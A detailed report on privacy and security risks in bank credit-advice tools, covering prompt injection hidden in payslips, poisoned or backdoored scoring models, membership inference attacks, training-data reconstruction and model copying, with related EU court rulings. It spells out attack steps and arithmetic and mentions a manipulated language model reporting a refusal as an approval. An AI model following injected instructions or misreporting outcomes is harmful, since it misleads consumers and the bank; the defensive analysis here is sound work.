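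### Keeping the decision outside the language model

Because filters miss some injections and wording can influence a model even without an attack, it is safer to limit what the language model can do. The tool can treat documents as data by extracting a few specified fields from a payslip, such as net pay, month and employer, and discarding all other text. The component that reads the document should not be able to access customer records or start an action. Ordinary software then checks that net pay is a number within a plausible range before passing it on. According to Alparslan, NIST likewise advises connecting untrusted sources only through defined interfaces.

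This stops a command in the payslip from reaching the rest of the tool, but the extracted figure may still be wrong, since 480 and 840 are both plausible amounts. The bank still has to compare the figure with a credit database or ask the consumer to confirm it. Confirmation helps if a stranger planted the text or the model misread the document, but not if the consumer planted the text herself.

Fixed rules should then control eligibility and submission. In the example tool, ordinary program code would subtract the expenses, call the scoring model, apply the 10 percent limit and select from the bank's loans. The language model would ask the questions, record the answers in fixed fields and explain the result. It could not approve anything, even if it followed hidden instructions in the text it had read. To submit an application, the consumer would have to press a button on a code-generated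 page that shows the recorded figures. The code would load only her own data into the conversation, so an injection could not reveal anyone else's.

The limit itself also belongs in the code, not in the language model's hidden instructions. Hui and colleagues (2024) developed an automated method for extracting such instructions from applications and tested it on financial and other data.

This separation also reduces the effect of wording. Two consumers with the same figures in the same fields get the same recommendation, whatever their grammar. The model might still ask one of them fewer follow-up questions or misinterpret her answers, so the bank should compare the recorded fields as well as the recommendations in its tests. A manipulated model could also describe a refusal as an approval in its explanation, so the code should display the recommendation itself, apart from the model's text.

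The main argument against fixed rules is that they leave out information that does not fit into a field. A good adviser would take into account a consumer's remark that her employer is about to close. A language model can identify such a remark as relevant, and a tool that discards it gives worse advice. The bank can keep much of this benefit by letting the model add concerns but not remove them. A remark about the employer could trigger another question or a referral to a human adviser, but no remark could raise the loan amount or switch off a check. An injection could then cause unnecessary referrals, but these would not put anyone into debt.

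Current evidence gives little reason to let the model make the decision alone. The best model in the mortgage test by Toles and colleagues scored 80.8 percent on F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A method that accounts for the model's confidence raised this to 83.6 percent. Newer models have come out since the test appeared in June 2026, but a higher score would not solve the injection problem.

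Fixed rules do not protect against a poisoned scoring model, because the code applies the 10 percent limit to the model's risk estimate even when that estimate is false. The affordability calculation gives some protection, since it uses the consumer's own figures and no training data. If a backdoor reduced the example consumer's estimated risk to 1 percent, the code would still refuse her a loan of 10,000 euros over 24 months, because the instalments would be about 452 euros a month and she has only 260 euros a month left for them.

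## Finding out whether a person's record was used in training

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has someone's details enters them into the tool and works out from the answer whether that person's record was among the loans used to train the scoring model. Unlike poisoned data and hidden instructions, this attack doesn't change what the tool recommends.

### What membership reveals about a borrower

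If a bank trained its scoring model on its own past loans, anyone who finds out that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person borrowed from that bank. An ex-partner in a dispute over maintenance payments or a competitor looking for customers might want to know this. For most borrowers, the disclosure is fairly minor.

Finding out whether a person's record was used in training becomes a serious privacy risk when an organisation selected the records by outcome. Some lenders build separate models to predict how much of a defaulted loan they will recover, and train them only on defaulters. A debt advice centre could train a model on its clients' files to suggest repayment plans. In both cases, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person got into financial trouble, even if the model's outputs concern something else.

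In the standard version of the attack, the attacker knows all the model's inputs for that person and whether she repaid. A broker who filled in her application would know most of this, as would someone with a stolen loan file. An attacker who doesn't know the outcome can test the record twice, once as repaid and once as defaulted. If only the second version looks like a training record, the attacker also learns that she defaulted.

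### Why training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training records. The usual measure of error for one record is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true outcome. Suppose a former borrower with the same figures as the example consumer defaulted. A model that puts her default risk at 13.4 percent has a loss of −ln 0.134, or 2.01, on her record. If a more flexible model learned from her record and puts the risk at 20 percent, the loss is 1.61. A surprisingly low loss is therefore a sign that the record was used in training.

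The size of the trace depends on how closely the model can fit individual people. By a standard approximation, if a bank fitted the three-parameter example model to 50,000 loans, adding one typical record would change the estimate for that record by about 0.005 percentage points. Drawing a different 50,000 loans from the same population would typically change it by about 0.26 points, so the trace is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A decision tree, however, can store a borrower's outcome exactly if it keeps splitting until she is alone at an end point.

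A model overfits when it performs much better on its training records than on new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proved that overfitting alone makes it possible for an attacker to infer whether a record was used in training. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was used whenever the model's prediction for it is correct. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker mistakes for training records. The difference between the two rates equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones.

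*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) describes a neural network for shopping records that was right about every training record and 83.4 percent of new ones. That difference may be of little use to an attacker, because the simple attack would identify all the members but also wrongly label 83.4 percent of non-members as members.

A model can also reveal whose records it was trained on without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues designed a training program that adds artificial records derived from a secret key. Anyone with the key can then query the finished model in a particular way to find out who was in the data. In their tests on image recognition networks, the added records reduced accuracy very little. A dishonest supplier could supply a bank with such a model, so a small gap between training and test accuracy is reassuring but doesn't prove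 that a model is safe.

### From one threshold to a test for each person

The loss threshold attack classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is below a certain value, using the same cutoff for every record. This is unreliable for people whose outcomes are easy to predict. A borrower with a high income and no debts who repaid her loan has a low loss under almost any model, whether or not the bank trained on her record.

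*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the attack on an image classifier. When half the candidate records came from the training data, the attack was right 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of records with the lowest losses, which the attack treats as most likely to be training data, it was right only 48 percent of the time.

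In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues introduced a way to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. The attacker gathers records similar to the target's training data and uses them to train shadow models, which imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can label its outputs "in" or "out" and train another model to tell the two apart. They then apply that model to the target's outputs.

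The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, uses shadow models to set a separate standard for each person:

1. Train many shadow models, half with the person's record and half without it.
2. Take the probability p that each model gives to the true outcome, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the "in" models and for the "out" models.
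4. Query the real model, calculate its φ, and compare how well the two curves explain it:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the bell curve with the given mean and variance. The attacker answers "member" if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

For the former borrower who defaulted, φ is the log-odds of default. Suppose the shadow models trained without her record average −1.87, or a 13.4 percent chance of default, and those trained with it average −1.39, or 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. If the bank's model returns 20 percent, Λ is about 180, meaning that this result is about 180 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. If the standard deviation were 0.5, Λ would be only about 1.6.

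LiRA can require hundreds of shadow models, and in its strongest form the attacker has to train new ones for each person. This is a real obstacle with large neural networks but a small one with a logistic regression that trains in seconds. Zarifzadeh and colleagues developed a cheaper attack, RMIA, which compares the person with many other people:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)]

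Pr(x|θ) is the probability that the target model θ gives to person x's true outcome, and Pr(x) is the average probability that comparable models give to it. For the former borrower, the first ratio, Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x), is 20 / 13.4, or about 1.49. The attacker calculates the same ratio for other people z and counts how many have ratios below the borrower's by a chosen margin. If 990 out of 1,000 do, her score is 0.99.

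In tests on image classifiers with two comparison models, RMIA identified 1.71 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, against 0.76 percent for LiRA's strongest form. With 254 models, RMIA identified 4.31 percent, against 3.39 percent for LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also found RMIA the strongest attack on boosted trees, so it is a sensible choice for banks that use these models.

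### Why a low false positive rate matters

Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's threat to privacy. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies a known 0.1 percent of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 percent of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first completely exposes some people and the second is practically useless. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. By that measure, the loss threshold attack with 60 percent accuracy identified nobody.

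What a positive answer is worth also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent true positive rate at a 0.1 percent false positive rate, and the attacker tests 100,000 people:

| Members among the 100,000 | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Share of named people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 98 percent |
| 5,000 | 250 | 95 | 72 percent |
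| 1,000 | 50 | 99 | 34 percent |

The last column is the attack's precision. Most research assumes the first row, but an attacker who tests a list of local residents is closer to the second or third. An ex-partner who already suspects that the borrower had a loan at this bank starts from better odds, so a positive answer is much stronger evidence for that person.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found further reasons for caution. Researchers often set the attack's threshold using the target model's own training records, which an outsider doesn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez used only shadow models to set it, the actual false positive rate drifted from the intended one. When at most one in ten candidate records came from the training data, precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels. When they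 retrained the model, the set of records that the attack identified as training data also changed considerably. They tested images and shopping records, so these effects may be larger or smaller for loan data.

### Measurements on loans and other tables

The calculation that each person leaves only a small trace in an ordinary logistic regression assumes that no weight depends on just a few people. If a model has a separate weight for every postcode and only one past borrower lived in a particular postcode, her outcome largely determines that weight. Secure research facilities typically require a regression to have at least ten more records than parameters, but a model with this flaw could easily meet that requirement.

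The risk for tree-based models varies much more with their settings. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) used LiRA on single trees, random forests and XGBoost, across about 73,600 combinations of dataset and settings. Deep trees, large numbers of trees and end points with few records increased the risk. The random forest that a single forged record could fool in Alparslan's poisoning experiments also had these features.

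The risk was largely unrelated to a model's accuracy on new records, so a bank can often reduce it without losing much accuracy. On one dataset, excluding the riskiest random forest settings lowered the model's best achievable ranking score by 0.005 and the attack's ranking score by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These tests used medical data, and three of the six datasets had fewer than 2,000 patients. Only 451 of the combinations gave a statistically significant result at the looser of two strict false positive limits, and only 97 did at the tighter one. This is partly because the samples were small. With 1,000 people whose records were not used in training, a 0.1 percent false positive rate means wrongly flagging one person, and one case is too few to show much.

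For a tabular foundation model, a record is a member if it is among the past loans given to the model as examples. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on one of these models, TabPFN, using German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans. Random guessing would identify 1 percent of members at the false positive rate in the table.

| What the attacker sees or does | Members identified at a 1 percent false positive rate |
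|---|---|
| Sees only the predicted outcome | 1.7 percent |
| Sees the probability | 4.7 percent |
| Also adds 5 false copies of the record | 61.4 percent |
| Also adds 10 false copies | 85.5 percent |
| Also adds 20 false copies | 99.8 percent |

In another experiment on the same dataset, seeing the probability was enough to identify 10.9 percent of members, so the second row is uncertain.

The false copies carry the wrong outcome. If the person's real record is among the training examples, it counteracts them, and if it isn't, the model is trained only on the false outcome for that person. The attacker needs write access to the loan table, as in Alparslan's experiments.

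Without write access, the threat on this dataset is modest. If the attack identifies 4.7 percent of members and one candidate in a hundred is a member, fewer than one in twenty of the people it names would be members. The problem remains with larger datasets. On a bank marketing dataset with 45,211 records, the attack that uses the model's output probabilities identified 8.6 percent of members at the same false positive rate.

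Some people are at greater risk than these averages suggest. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the attack succeeded on each record in a maternal health dataset. For the most exposed record, the attack was right almost every time against TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2. A bank should expect the same for borrowers with unusual finances, although this experiment did not use loan data.

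A foundation model might also reveal something about the data its developer trained it on before supplying it to the bank. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some models reveal which datasets they were pre-trained on, while Real-TabPFN-2.5 and NanoTabPFN showed little or no such leakage. Such leakage matters to a bank whose supplier has trained the model on other lenders' loan data.

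### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy restricts how much any one record can change the result of training. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record, A the training method, and Y any set of possible models. The method is differentially private if

Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To apply this to membership inference, let Y be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". If S contains the person's record and S′ doesn't, the left side is the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

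TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. The table shows it for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and δ = 0.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Highest possible precision with one member per hundred candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 1 | 0.27 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 3 | 2.0 percent | 17 percent |
| 10 | 100 percent | 91 percent |

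At ε = 10, the formula gives a limit of 2,203 percent, which rules out nothing. The bank therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim of "differential privacy" unless the supplier also states ε.

The bank also needs to know whether the guarantee covers each loan or each person. If it covers each loan at ε = 1, a customer with three loans in the data has the protection in the third row, because the three ε values add up to 3.

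The most common method of private training limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. Developers can easily underestimate the privacy loss, ε. It must include the information revealed by trying several settings on the real data and keeping the best, and by using averages from that data to rescale incomes. Criteo AI Lab (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a supplier ran the private training correctly, without disclosing the data or the model. The proof is practical for models with up to about 10,000 parameters, which is enough for a typical logistic regression but far too few for a language model.

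### What the guarantee costs

Wahdany and colleagues measured how much privacy protection reduced accuracy on five small datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions in each outcome group, so guessing scores 50 percent. TabPFN without protection scored 76.7 percent. A neural network trained with clipping and noise scored 51.9 percent at ε = 1 and 52.3 percent at ε = 10, barely better than guessing.

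The researchers' own method, TabPATE, divides the past records among several copies of TabPFN. Each copy predicts outcomes for made-up people, and the method adds noise to the copies' votes. The bank then uses only the made-up people and the resulting labels. TabPATE scored 71.2 percent at ε = 10 but 55.6 percent at ε = 1. On German Credit, its best variant reached only 56.5 percent at ε = 10, compared with 67.2 percent for the unprotected model. A credit tool with a score that low would be much less useful.

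TabPATE reduced LiRA to nearly random guessing at both values of ε. The result at ε = 10 shows only that TabPATE resisted this one attack, because the formula offers almost no guarantee at that value.

The losses can fall mainly on the smaller group. At ε = 1, the neural network's ordinary accuracy was 73.1 percent, but its balanced accuracy was 51.9 percent. A model that nearly always predicts the more common outcome produces this pattern. In lending, that outcome is repayment, so such a model would miss most people who are about to default, and the tool would recommend loans to them.

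Small groups of borrowers probably face a similar problem, although these experiments didn't test it. Suppose a bank's data include 40 seasonal workers who repay reliably despite irregular incomes. A model can learn this only from their records, and differential privacy limits what it can learn from each one. With strong protection, the model may treat these workers like other people with irregular incomes and advise them against loans they could afford. A bank that adopts differential privacy therefore has to check its recommendations for such groups separately.

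PrivTab, a newer foundation model built by Alrawajfeh and colleagues, converts the past records into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that. Across 33 datasets, it was more accurate than private versions of logistic regression and a neural network at moderate to strong levels of protection. Fitting it to all the datasets took 30 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with about 400 hours for the private logistic regression. A small bank could manage that much computing, but it would still have to test the model's accuracy on its own loans.

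Differential privacy is often unnecessary for an ordinary scoring model that has few parameters and was trained on many past loans. Jebreel and Sánchez found that standard measures against overfitting weakened the LiRA attack considerably without making the model less accurate. These measures don't guarantee privacy, so the case for differential privacy is stronger when revealing that someone's record was in the training data would itself harm them, as with a model trained only on defaulters.

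### An unrealistic attack, or a good audit?

Critics object that membership inference assumes an unrealistic attacker, one who knows the borrower's full record, has thousands of similar records, can copy the bank's training method and can query the tool without limit. Someone who already knew that much about a borrower would have little left to learn. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that published results have overstated the danger, and the evidence supports them for attacks by outsiders on an ordinary scoring model.

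The objection is much weaker when the bank runs the attack itself. The bank has the loan records, the training program and the list of people whose records were used, so assumptions that are unrealistic for an outsider are true for the bank. Preen and Smith give their simulated attacker this advantage to estimate the worst case. The test also gives early warning of other leaks. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker who can infer a hidden attribute better for people in the training data than for others can also infer membership. A bank that finds strong membership leakage before launch can change the model while this is still easy.

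An audit can still mislead if the bank chooses the wrong non-members. Suppose it trained on loans from 2020 to 2024 and uses applicants from 2026 for comparison. Incomes and prices have risen since, so an attack could separate the two groups by date and appear to detect membership. The bank should set aside a random part of the same loans before training. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it needs to set aside at least 10,000 loans, which would produce about ten false alarms.

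The bank can first check the gap between training and test loss and, for tree models, the number of borrowers at each end point. Preen and Smith found that warning signs in a tree's structure reliably indicated leakage, but their absence did not show that a model was safe. RMIA with a few comparison models is a reasonable next step, followed by LiRA if the results are worrying or the records are especially sensitive. The bank should report the risk for the most exposed borrowers as well as the average. Retraining can change which borrowers a single run flags, so the bank should repeat the test before removing anyone's record.

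### Tools from regulators and researchers

The French data protection authority, CNIL, is developing a software library for testing whether a model leaks personal data. *PANAME* (2025) announced the 18-month project, which CNIL is running with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the digital regulation experts at PEReN and a publicly funded privacy research programme. The partners plan to make at least part of the library open source. According to CNIL, existing attack software is scattered across the research literature, needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and follows no common standard.

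In CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)*, published in March 2026, the partners invited organisations to try the library. The library's results could support a claim that a model is anonymous, though the legal test covers more than membership inference.

Banks can run these tests before PANAME is available. Preen and Smith are adding their checks for tree-based models to SACRO-ML, an open-source package that also runs LiRA. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Meta that combines membership, extraction and reconstruction attacks. *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues) uses artificial records as the non-members and needs no retraining, which suits a bank that has already trained on all its loans.

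A bank that buys a finished model has to rely on its supplier for this audit too. It can ask for the attacks used, the true positive rates at false positive rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, the results for the most exposed records, and the per-person values of ε and δ if the supplier used differential privacy.

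## Recovering personal data or the model itself

Membership inference reveals only whether the developer trained on a person's record. Other attacks try to recover a fact about one person, the old loan records, or the scoring model itself. These attacks are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use "model inversion" to mean both working out one person's hidden attribute and building a typical record of a group.

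| Attacker's goal | Who is exposed | What the attacker usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a hidden attribute | One known person, often a current applicant | Her other details and a result from the model |
| Recover a typical record | A whole group, or one person if the group has only one member | Many queries |
| Reconstruct training records | Past borrowers | The model's files |
| Copy the model | The bank or its supplier | Queries, sometimes very few |

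### Working out a debt from a score

Suppose the example consumer's employer sees a printout of her result, which shows a 13.4 percent probability of default. The employer already knows that she takes home 2,400 euros a month. Anyone who also has the model's weights can solve for the one remaining unknown:

z = ln(0.134 / 0.866) = −1.87

debt ratio = (−1.87 + 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.4) / 3.0 = 0.35

She therefore spends about 840 euros a month on debts. The tool rounds the percentage, but the employer can still work out the true figure to within about seven euros. If the tool is public, the employer can get the same answer without the weights by entering her income and trying different debt amounts until the tool returns 13.4 percent.

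If the printout shows only a band of 10 to 15 percent, the debt ratio could be between 0.24 and 0.40, which means she repays roughly 580 to 950 euros. If it shows only "not recommended", the employer learns that she repays at least 580 euros.

This attack reveals information about a current applicant but nothing about the training data. It would work just as well on a formula written without any loan data. Differential privacy, which limits how much one training record can affect the model, therefore doesn't protect her. The attack is harder on a real model with dozens of inputs, because the employer would have to know nearly all the others to solve for one.

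### Inversion or informed guessing?

The term "model inversion" comes from medicine. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. As *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) describes, their attacker had access to the model, a patient's dose and some basic information about the dataset, and wanted to know the patient's genetic markers. The method works when the hidden attribute has only a few possible values:

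1. Complete the patient's record with each possible value in turn.
2. Run the model on each version and see how well the result fits the known dose.
3. Combine this with how common each value is in the population, and choose the most probable one.

The same method works on past borrowers. Suppose an attacker knows that a former borrower took home 2,400 euros and later defaulted, and wants to know whether her debt ratio was 0.15 or 0.45. Four out of five people with that income have the lower ratio. The example model estimates a default risk of 7.8 percent at the lower ratio and 17.2 percent at the higher one, so the probability that she had high debts is

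0.2 × 17.2 / (0.2 × 17.2 + 0.8 × 7.8) = 0.36

The model raises the probability from 20 to 36 percent, but the attacker's best guess is still the lower ratio.

*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) uses a simpler rule based on the model's confidence. The attacker tries each value and keeps the one for which the model predicts the known outcome most confidently. If the model is wrong for every value, the attacker keeps the one with the least confident prediction.

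Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, questioned whether such attacks extract anything from the model. Imputation means filling in a missing value from patterns in similar data. An attacker who knows someone's age, job and income can often guess other facts this way, without querying any model. On census data and Texas hospital records, imputation was more accurate than three existing attacks, including the confidence rule, and about as accurate as a fourth. They concluded that, in these settings, the black-box attacks posed no significant privacy risk beyond imputation. They also studied white-box attacks, which can extract more.

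The objection is convincing for the former borrower but does not apply to the employer. Her 13.4 percent is calculated from her actual debts, so it contains information about her that no population statistic could supply. Someone attacking the former borrower's privacy has only her outcome and a general pattern, which would be nearly the same if the bank had never lent to her.

A bank that tests for attribute inference should run an imputation model on the same background information and count only how much better the attack does. If the attack does no better on people whose records are in the training data than on others, it has not shown a leak from that data.

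### Typical records of a group

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues extended inversion to models that return confidence values, including face recognition models. The attacker adjusts an image step by step to raise the model's confidence that the image shows a particular person. According to *Robust Privacy* (2026), this produced recognisable faces with only black-box access. Later attackers did not need confidence values. They made small changes to the input and recorded when the predicted label changed.

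The faces were recognisable because each class in the model was one person. A scoring model has only two classes, repaid and defaulted, each with thousands of people in it. An attacker who searches the example model for the profile it rates most certain to default gets an income near zero and a debt ratio of 1, an extreme case that matches no actual borrower. This kind of inversion is a minor threat to past borrowers, but it does apply to the second model in a tool that checks identity by face or voice.

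### Rebuilding the training records of a random forest

Some models reveal actual training records. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) recovered the training data of random forests using only information that the widely used software library scikit-learn stores by default.

Each tree in such a forest stores the number of training records with each outcome that reached each branch. Suppose one tree sorts borrowers by whether they rent and whether they earn less than 2,000 euros, and its counts show that exactly one defaulter met both conditions. Another tree might show that one defaulter was under 30 and had three credit cards. The attacker can't tell from these counts whether this is the same person, but every further tree rules out some combinations. Ferry and colleagues used a constraint solver, a general program for finding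 values that satisfy many conditions at once, to search for a set of records consistent with all the counts in the forest.

Tests of the attack used criminal records, census data and the records of credit card customers in Taiwan, for whom the model predicted default. Each forest was trained on data from 100 randomly chosen people, and the credit records had 22 yes-or-no attributes. The attacker had the complete model and knew the number of records and the possible values of each attribute.

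The result depended mainly on bagging, a common technique of training each tree on a random sample in which some records appear several times and others not at all. Without bagging, the attack recovered every attribute of every person from the deepest forests on all three datasets. With bagging, it recovered about 90 to 95 percent of the data, because the attacker no longer knew whose records each tree had been trained on.

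That range makes the attack on bagged forests look stronger than it was. On the credit data, random guesses that follow the format of the records are right for about 74 percent of attributes. The solver also often ran out of time. With the library's default settings, which include bagging, 100 trees and no limit on depth, it found no solution for the credit data within five hours in four of five runs. The average error rates exclude these runs.

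Dataset size also limits the attack. Without bagging, the solver took an average of two and a half minutes for 100 credit records and an hour and 42 minutes for 500. If the trend that Ferry and colleagues fitted continued, 50,000 loans would take about twelve years on the same computer. They expect better solvers to reduce such times. Small, sensitive datasets are already vulnerable. Without bagging, the attack recovered 300 credit records in about 40 minutes, and a model that predicts how much of a defaulted loan the bank will get back might be trained on no more records than that.

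The recovered records contain no names, and they show an amount such as income only as a range between two thresholds. But an attacker who knows a borrower's age, job and postcode may recognise her record, so a bank could not plausibly call such a forest anonymous. Knowing some attributes also made the attack better at recovering the rest.

### Does adding noise to the counts help?

*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to forests whose developers added random noise to the counts. The solver looks for the combination of records and noise that best explains the published numbers. The table shows the percentage of attributes it got wrong on the credit data, for forests of ten trees trained on 100 people. A smaller ε means more noise. Random guessing gets 26 percent of attributes wrong.

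| ε | 3 levels deep | 5 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 32 | 37 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 31 |
| 5 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| 30 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that the only forests fully resistant to the attack predicted no better than a model that gives everyone the same answer. But their detailed results include some exceptions, mostly forests with one or thirty trees.

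The imputation objection also applies here. The random guesses are not weighted by how common each attribute is, so someone with ordinary statistics about credit card customers would probably guess better without access to the forest. Part of the gap between 20 and 26 percent at ε = 1 may therefore reflect general knowledge about the population. Such knowledge cannot explain the perfect reconstructions from unprotected forests, since no statistic gives every attribute of every person.

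Joint training can also expose personal data. *TimberStrike* (2025) describes an attack on jointly trained boosted trees in which a participant who follows all the rules exploits the trees and summary statistics that another participant sends. The attack estimates the number of records and their outcomes from that participant's first tree, then refines the estimates with each later tree. Cooperative banks that pool their lending experience this way should test for this attack before they start.

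A supplier can make reconstruction harder by training with bagging and by deleting the counts from the files it delivers, though Ferry and colleagues did not test their attack without the counts. But many forests use the counts to calculate probabilities, and auditors may need them. The supplier could store each end point's probability instead, but from a probability of exactly one third, an attacker could still guess that the group has three, six or nine people. An ordinary logistic regression with a few weights avoids the problem.

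### Copying a model with three questions

An attacker can copy the model without access to its files if the tool displays exact probabilities. Converting each probability into z gives the attacker an equation for the weights. The example model has three unknown numbers, so three suitable answers determine it completely.

| Income entered | Debt ratio entered | Probability shown | z |
|---|---|---|---|
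| 2,000 euros | 0 | 6.9 percent | −2.60 |
| 3,000 euros | 0 | 3.2 percent | −3.40 |
| 2,000 euros | 0.5 | 25.0 percent | −1.10 |

An extra thousand euros of income lowers z by 0.8, so the weight on income is −0.8. Raising the debt ratio by 0.5 raises z by 1.5, so the weight on the debt ratio is 3.0. Subtracting the effect of income from −2.60 leaves −1.0 for the constant. Even with the rounded percentages in the table, the attacker gets −0.81, 3.01 and −0.99. The three profiles must vary both income and the debt ratio, because the attacker could not work out the weight on the debt ratio if it were the same in all three.

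Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that this kind of equation solving works on linear models in general. Recovering a logistic regression with 28 numerical inputs takes 29 suitable answers from it.

Hiding the probability slows the attacker down but doesn't prevent copying. If the tool returns only "recommended" or "not recommended", the attacker can fix the debt ratio and search for the income at which the answer changes, halving the range with each query. Ten queries narrow a range of 10,000 euros to about 10 euros. Repeating this at a second debt ratio gives another point on the boundary, and two points determine a straight line. After about 20 queries, the attacker has a copy that gives almost the same recommendations, though not the same percentages.

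Copying the model mainly harms the bank or its supplier, because competitors could use the copy for free. But a copy also makes other attacks easier. Applicants and brokers can try out false answers on it without the bank noticing, and someone testing whether a person's record was in the training data needs fewer queries to the real tool.

### What the law requires the bank to explain

Banks and credit bureaus often cite the risk of copying when they refuse to explain a score. The European Court of Justice limited that defence in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. It disclosed little about the calculation except that certain data had equal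 weight, and it withheld the rest as a trade secret.

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give the woman it had scored the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and the intervals within which different people get the same value. The European Court of Justice instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

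A company that considers part of this information a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the consumer may see. National law may not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done.

The right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A credit score can count as one if the lender's decision depends heavily on it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that German courts of first instance generally interpret this condition broadly. A tool that combines advice with an automatic credit decision would normally meet it. It is less clear whether a standalone advice tool would, since the user can ignore the recommendation and apply anyway.

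Two months after the European ruling, the German regional court LG Bayreuth applied it to the credit bureau SCHUFA (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). The claimant had applied for several consumer loans of about 2,500 or 3,000 euros and been refused each time. The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score it had sent to the lenders and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. If several similar items make no difference individually, SCHUFA must group them and state what the score would have been without the group. The court also awarded the claimant 3,000 euros in damages.

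LG Bayreuth saw no indication that outsiders could rebuild SCHUFA's system from such answers. It added that SCHUFA's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies that supply it with data. SCHUFA had announced that it would provide comparable information in future.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden decided in November 2025 that SCHUFA must explain the specific factors and weighting behind an individual score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. But other German courts have dismissed similar claims and accepted the trade-secret defence.

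### Could someone rebuild the score from these explanations?

The Bayreuth court's finding would be wrong for a model as simple as the example. Suppose the bank sends the consumer the explanation that the court ordered, and "without" an item means that the item adds nothing to z. Her probability of default is 13.4 percent. It would be 51.2 percent without her income and 5.1 percent without her debts. These probabilities correspond to z values of −1.87, 0.05 and −2.92. Leaving out her income of 2.4 thousand euros raises z by 1.92, so the weight on income is −0.8. The weight on the debt ratio can be calculated the same way, so a single letter reveals the whole model. If the bank replaced the missing item with an average instead, letters to two customers with different figures would be enough.

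The finding is more plausible for SCHUFA, although its method has a similar structure. Blasek (2025) notes that SCHUFA names logistic regression as an example of its method but does not disclose how much each item counts. Suppose a score uses ten characteristics, each divided into five ranges with their own points. One letter then reveals the points for only one range of each characteristic, so an outsider would need at least five letters from very different people, and in practice many more. SCHUFA also calculates different scores for different industries, and a competitor who worked out the formula would still lack SCHUFA's data. The court's reasoning therefore doesn't automatically apply to a bank with a short formula and a public website.

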